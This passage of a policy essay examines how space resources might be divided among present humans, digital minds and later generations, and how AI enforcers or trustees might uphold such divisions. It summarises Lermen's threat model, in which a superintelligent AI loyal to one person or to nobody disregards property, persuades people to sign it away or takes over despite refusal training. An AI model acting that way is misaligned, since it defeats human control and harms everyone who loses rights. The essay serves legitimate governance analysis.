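The government might then spend its money where it would support the most life. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this would favour digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Humans would be excluded because they are more expensive to support, regardless of when they arrived. If the government instead gave priority to whoever needed most, people could design minds with enormous needs. A mind that suffered terribly without a whole galaxy would have a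 stronger claim than a human who could manage with a moon. Under either rule, the government would still need to limit reproduction or charge those who create new minds.

### A protected share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds get the remaining 99.99 per cent. They suggest that this could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. The Arb Research essay criticises them for not explaining this figure, but suggests they may assume that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already extremely rich. In space, 0.01 per cent would be about 25 million stars for each person now alive, which makes the assumption plausible for anyone who mainly wants a comfortable life. It is less plausible for someone who wants to live as long as physics allows, or who cares about what happens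 to the rest of the universe.

In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimums, though they find the larger ones harder to defend. Everyone should at least have access to a fantastically good life. Each person might also get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or about two million stars. For eight billion people, this would add up to less than 0.001 per cent of the total. The most generous suggestion is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10 per cent.

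A protected share of this kind creates a closed list of claimants alongside an open one. Copying could not dilute the share, so humans would not have to fear being outnumbered. If it belonged only to people alive at the start, the goatherd's niece would be born a week too late to qualify. If it covered all humans born later, she would qualify, but the share per person would fall as the human population grew, and a digital copy of her would still be excluded. If the share were 0.01 per cent, digital minds would lose almost nothing by being excluded. At 10 per cent, they would have much better reason to ask why having a human body should entitle someone to so many stars.

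## What changes when an AI administers the allocation

A protected share for humans has value only if someone enforces it. Courts, coastguards and officials enforced the rules on permits, fish and land, and governments could rewrite those rules later. If AI systems enforce the rules, the result depends on whose instructions they follow and whether anyone can still change those instructions.

### Would present property count at all?

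In *On owning galaxies* (January 2026), Simon Lermen attacks the idea that people will one day trade AI shares for galaxies. He describes property rights as entries in government databases, which last only while somebody powerful upholds them. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they were stronger. He doubts that a chief executive who had made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself would step down because the board had a legal right to remove him. An AI loyal to nobody would have even less reason to respect a share certificate. Even if it obeyed the letter of the law, it could probably talk people into signing everything away.

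Scott Alexander replied that if AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, nobody gets anything. But he sees a strong possibility that AI will follow its "spec", a company's document on how its models should behave. He guesses that specs will still require AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. Property would then survive, partly because rich people want it to and partly because nobody has time to replace it during the transition. Secretly rewriting the spec to favour one executive would need the help of many employees, and Alexander points out that OpenAI's safety researchers have repeatedly quit and founded competitors.

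Lermen objected that OpenAI wrote its spec for chatbots, and that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't make it want to follow the rules once it could take over. He added that the spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which counts against expecting them to uphold property rights. Another commenter asked whether a whole company might align its AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense, even if one executive couldn't.

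Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason for AIs to respect property without being told to. Alaska's private and state wealth is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Similarly, if AIs owned property too, each would worry that if AIs robbed humans, the others might rob it next. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also recommend letting AIs own property and make contracts, but they expect peace to come from trade with humans. Assadi said on the podcast AXRP that his argument works even if AIs have no use for human labour.

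Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI is far ahead of all the others, or if AIs cooperate so well that they don't need property law. AIs might also agree to respect only each other's property. Lermen expects something like this, and compares human contracts to the marks that dogs leave on trees. Assadi thinks this is less likely if AIs join human firms gradually, and he puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent. People who expect a century of progress in a decade should find his argument less reassuring.

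The table shows what each assumption would mean for existing property and for the galaxies.

| Whom or what the AI follows | Existing property | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goals, with no need of anyone else | Lost | The AI keeps them |
| One executive or a small group | Survives if they allow it | They decide |
| A company's spec and national law | Mostly survives | Whoever can change the law decides |
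| Its own interest in secure property, among many AIs | Survives | Undecided, since nobody owns them yet |
| The interests of humanity as a whole | Could change hands | The AI weighs everyone's claims |

Shares in an AI company do not automatically become claims to galaxies in any of these cases. Alexander's reply defends pensions and houses well, but an AI that carried existing law forward would also carry forward the Outer Space Treaty, which gives shareholders nothing beyond the solar system. Assadi's AIs would have no reason to panic if governments divided the galaxies equally, because that would take nothing from any owner. Existing holders would need a new rule to favour them, and the AI might then enforce that rule for a very long time.

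### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's proposal of August 2026 takes its name from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property. On Earth, such a government can punish offenders, but news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Even galaxies close to the crime might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the fighting to others. Private bargains face the same delay. If Andy in Andromeda cheated on his agreement with Earl, Earl would keep paying for about two million years before he found out.

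If defending a star is much easier than attacking one, most settlers could live safely without a common government. But Forethought lists three kinds of harm that a single settlement could still do. It could start a wasteful race for resources, or create enormous suffering that its neighbours were powerless to stop. It might even be able to destroy everything around it, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would wipe out matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Even small risks add up across many settlements. If a billion settled stars each had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand would.

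Under the proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI with a short list of prohibitions. To remain stronger than anyone else in the new colony, the AI watches the growth of industry, checks any new superintelligence and audits how people use their computers. It stops any probe that doesn't carry a copy of it. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlers and perhaps collect taxes. Otherwise, the inhabitants govern themselves.

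Forethought concedes that this is a form of lock-in. The list of prohibitions could block moral progress if it is too long or too hard to change, but people will find ways round it if it is too short or too easy to change. The surveillance would be extensive, possibly covering every large factory in every star system, and some people would value the future less because of it. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the agreed list.

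Another drawback is that all the enforcers could share a fault. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that protection fails everywhere. With a hundred independent designs, a failure everywhere is almost impossible, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed. Using a hundred designs is better if the danger is theft, since most owners would still be safe, but much worse if one rogue settlement can destroy the rest.

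Even a short list of prohibitions affects who gets what, because one of its purposes is to protect property. Forethought leaves the division open, so the enforcers will defend whatever division people have agreed on by the time the probes leave, whether or not it is fair.

### Keeping a promise for a thousand years

Latecomers could gain a lot from an enforcer like this. Suppose human governments promise to keep a reserve for people born in a thousand years, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance they break the promise. The reserve then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving until those people are born. If an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year enforces the promise instead, the chance is 99.9 per cent. The seabed reserve had no protection against a powerful country that stayed outside the convention, but an AI enforcer could have stopped the first unlicensed ship.

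The same AI would be just as effective at protecting an allocation based on wealth. Human schemes often improved because somebody could stop enforcing the old rule. Europe's emissions permits expired every few years, which let governments move power companies to auctions. Stricter rules made American sulphur permits worthless. Squatters ignored the land laws until Congress changed them, but a latecomer who settled on an unused star would face enforcement from the first day.

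Human officials can refuse to carry out rules, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that they have strong reasons to resist abuses by their superiors. An AI built to obey would not fear prosecution or suffer a crisis of conscience. This could be a reason to build AI officials that can refuse unjust orders, but they might also refuse to defend the reserve.

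Reliable enforcement probably matters more to a reserve than to a division by wealth, because rich owners can hire their own defenders and people who don't exist yet can't. People could also instruct the AI to guard the unassigned part of space indefinitely but protect each owner's claim only for a fixed term. Owners would object, so this would be easier to agree on before anyone had a claim.

### Waiting before dividing

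The simplest way to keep a decision open is to delay it. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps of the Americas and gave the people who lived there no say. Columbus himself insisted until he died that he had reached Asia.

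In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests several ways to delay the allocation of space resources. Governments could ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of these resources, or require international approval first. They could agree now on limits that take effect only if AI progress suddenly accelerates, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new space law could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a condition might meet little resistance today, since hardly anyone expects it to matter.

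A delay that covered only distant galaxies could backfire, because whoever took over the solar system in the meantime would dominate the later negotiations. A commenter on Forethought's nightwatchman essay suggests a more gradual approach, in which everyone's resources grow tenfold and people then check the results before continuing. Reaching the billionfold increase in energy that the solar system offers would take about nine such steps. That would give people several chances to notice a mistake while everyone still lived close enough to correct it.

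The countries that can launch probes would decide how long to wait, because nobody else's restraint matters much. They are more likely to agree while none of them is sure of winning. Waiting benefits latecomers mainly because more of them will exist by the time of any vote.

### Agreements that expire

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a fairly successful precedent for MacAskill's proposal for laws that lapse unless people renew them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which was far ahead in the technology, founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

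The founders signed only interim agreements. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Other countries could join later, but their combined votes could not exceed 17 per cent, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. The most important decisions needed American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. The allies accepted these terms in return for a promise that everyone would negotiate again.

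The United States kept that promise. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company. They also had to safeguard members' existing investments. The leading incumbent therefore gave up control without losing its investment, which is close to what latecomers would want from a later review of space.

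However, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. The United States cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build, and was willing to give up influence later. The leader in AI might instead expect its advantage to grow, especially if it can also take resources in space. If so, it would have little reason to promise a new negotiation and even less reason to keep that promise. An AI enforcer could hold it to the promise, unless the leader alone had written the enforcer's instructions.

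The default if the parties can't agree on new terms also matters. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, and American negotiators tried to make the interim rules last as long as possible. If claims to space also continued until everyone agreed on something better, owners could keep their claims by stalling. Returning unrenewed claims to a common pool would give owners a reason to reach a deal.

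### Who votes on the rule

Forethought would let the enforcers accept updates from legitimate authorities. For example, if everyone votes for a new prohibition, every enforcer adopts it. This leaves open who counts as everyone. Suppose all of space is divided among the people alive at the start, and people born later get no share. If nobody dies and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, newcomers will outnumber owners after about 70 years. Suppose also that owners always vote to keep the division and newcomers always vote to end it. The outcome of a vote could then depend on whether newcomers are counted.

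| Voting rule | When newcomers can end the division |
|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to holdings | Never |
| One vote each, two thirds needed to change the division | After 110 years |
| One vote each, simple majority | After 70 years |
| One vote each, two thirds needed to renew the division | After 41 years |

Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the allocation protects owners, while requiring the same vote to renew it protects newcomers. In practice the vote would be less predictable, because some newcomers would expect to inherit and some owners would be generous, as the Alaskan shareholders were.

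Other proposals give more weight to those who are already powerful. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" decides which AI training practices are unsafe. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends an interim arrangement among democratic countries, each with a fixed share of the votes. Both may be easier to agree on than one vote per person. But if countries used the same voting weights to decide whether to renew a division of space, a country that was weak at the start would stay weak at every review. Fixed shares are tolerable if the arrangement actually ends, but they are a poor way to decide whether it should end.

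Even for today's AI, nobody has settled how easy such rules should be to change. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the document that governs Anthropic's models a second draft at best and thinks it is far too early to make it hard to amend. A first set of rules for other galaxies would presumably need at least as many corrections.

Distance limits voting more than any of these rules. People in most of the reachable galaxies could never send a vote back to Earth, but Earth could keep sending them instructions for a long time, so power would stay with whoever lived near where the probes began. Letting each galaxy vote on how to divide its own resources would avoid this. Latecomers born there could then take back stars from an owner billions of light-years away. But a local majority could also abolish a reserve meant for people born after them, unless the enforcer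 prevented any vote from changing it.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

An AI could also represent latecomers directly. English courts already do something similar when they consent to changes in a family trust on behalf of beneficiaries who haven't been born. Under a 1958 law, a judge may generally consent only if the change benefits those beneficiaries. An AI trustee could apply the same test whenever owners wanted to renew or amend a division of space, and block changes that left latecomers with less.

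This works for trusts because the unborn beneficiaries already have a share that the judge can compare with the new offer. If the original division gave latecomers nothing, a trustee with the same powers would have no share to defend. Such a trustee would therefore be better at protecting a share already reserved for latecomers than at obtaining one for them.

Simply giving latecomers a voice may still help. The economist Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues asked groups of three people in Japan to choose between two sums of money, where taking the larger one left less for later groups. When one member spoke for the later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose the smaller sum, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member. But the stakes were far smaller than in allocating a galaxy, and the participants had no voters or shareholders to answer to.

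Real offices of this kind have been fragile. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar post and merged it into the general ombudsman's office in 2012. Politicians could abolish both offices because future generations couldn't complain. An AI trustee could be much harder to dismiss, particularly if the enforcers refused to accept any change without its approval.

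Someone would still have to decide how many votes the AI trustee gets. If it cast one for every person who might ever live, it would outvote everyone alive on every question. Giving it only a veto over the reserve would avoid that. The trustee would also need instructions about whom it represents, because human descendants and digital minds might want very different things from the same star. If AI systems can hold claims, as Assadi proposes, a trustee for future digital minds might be bargaining for its own copies. Barring the trustee and its copies from receiving anything it wins could reduce that conflict.
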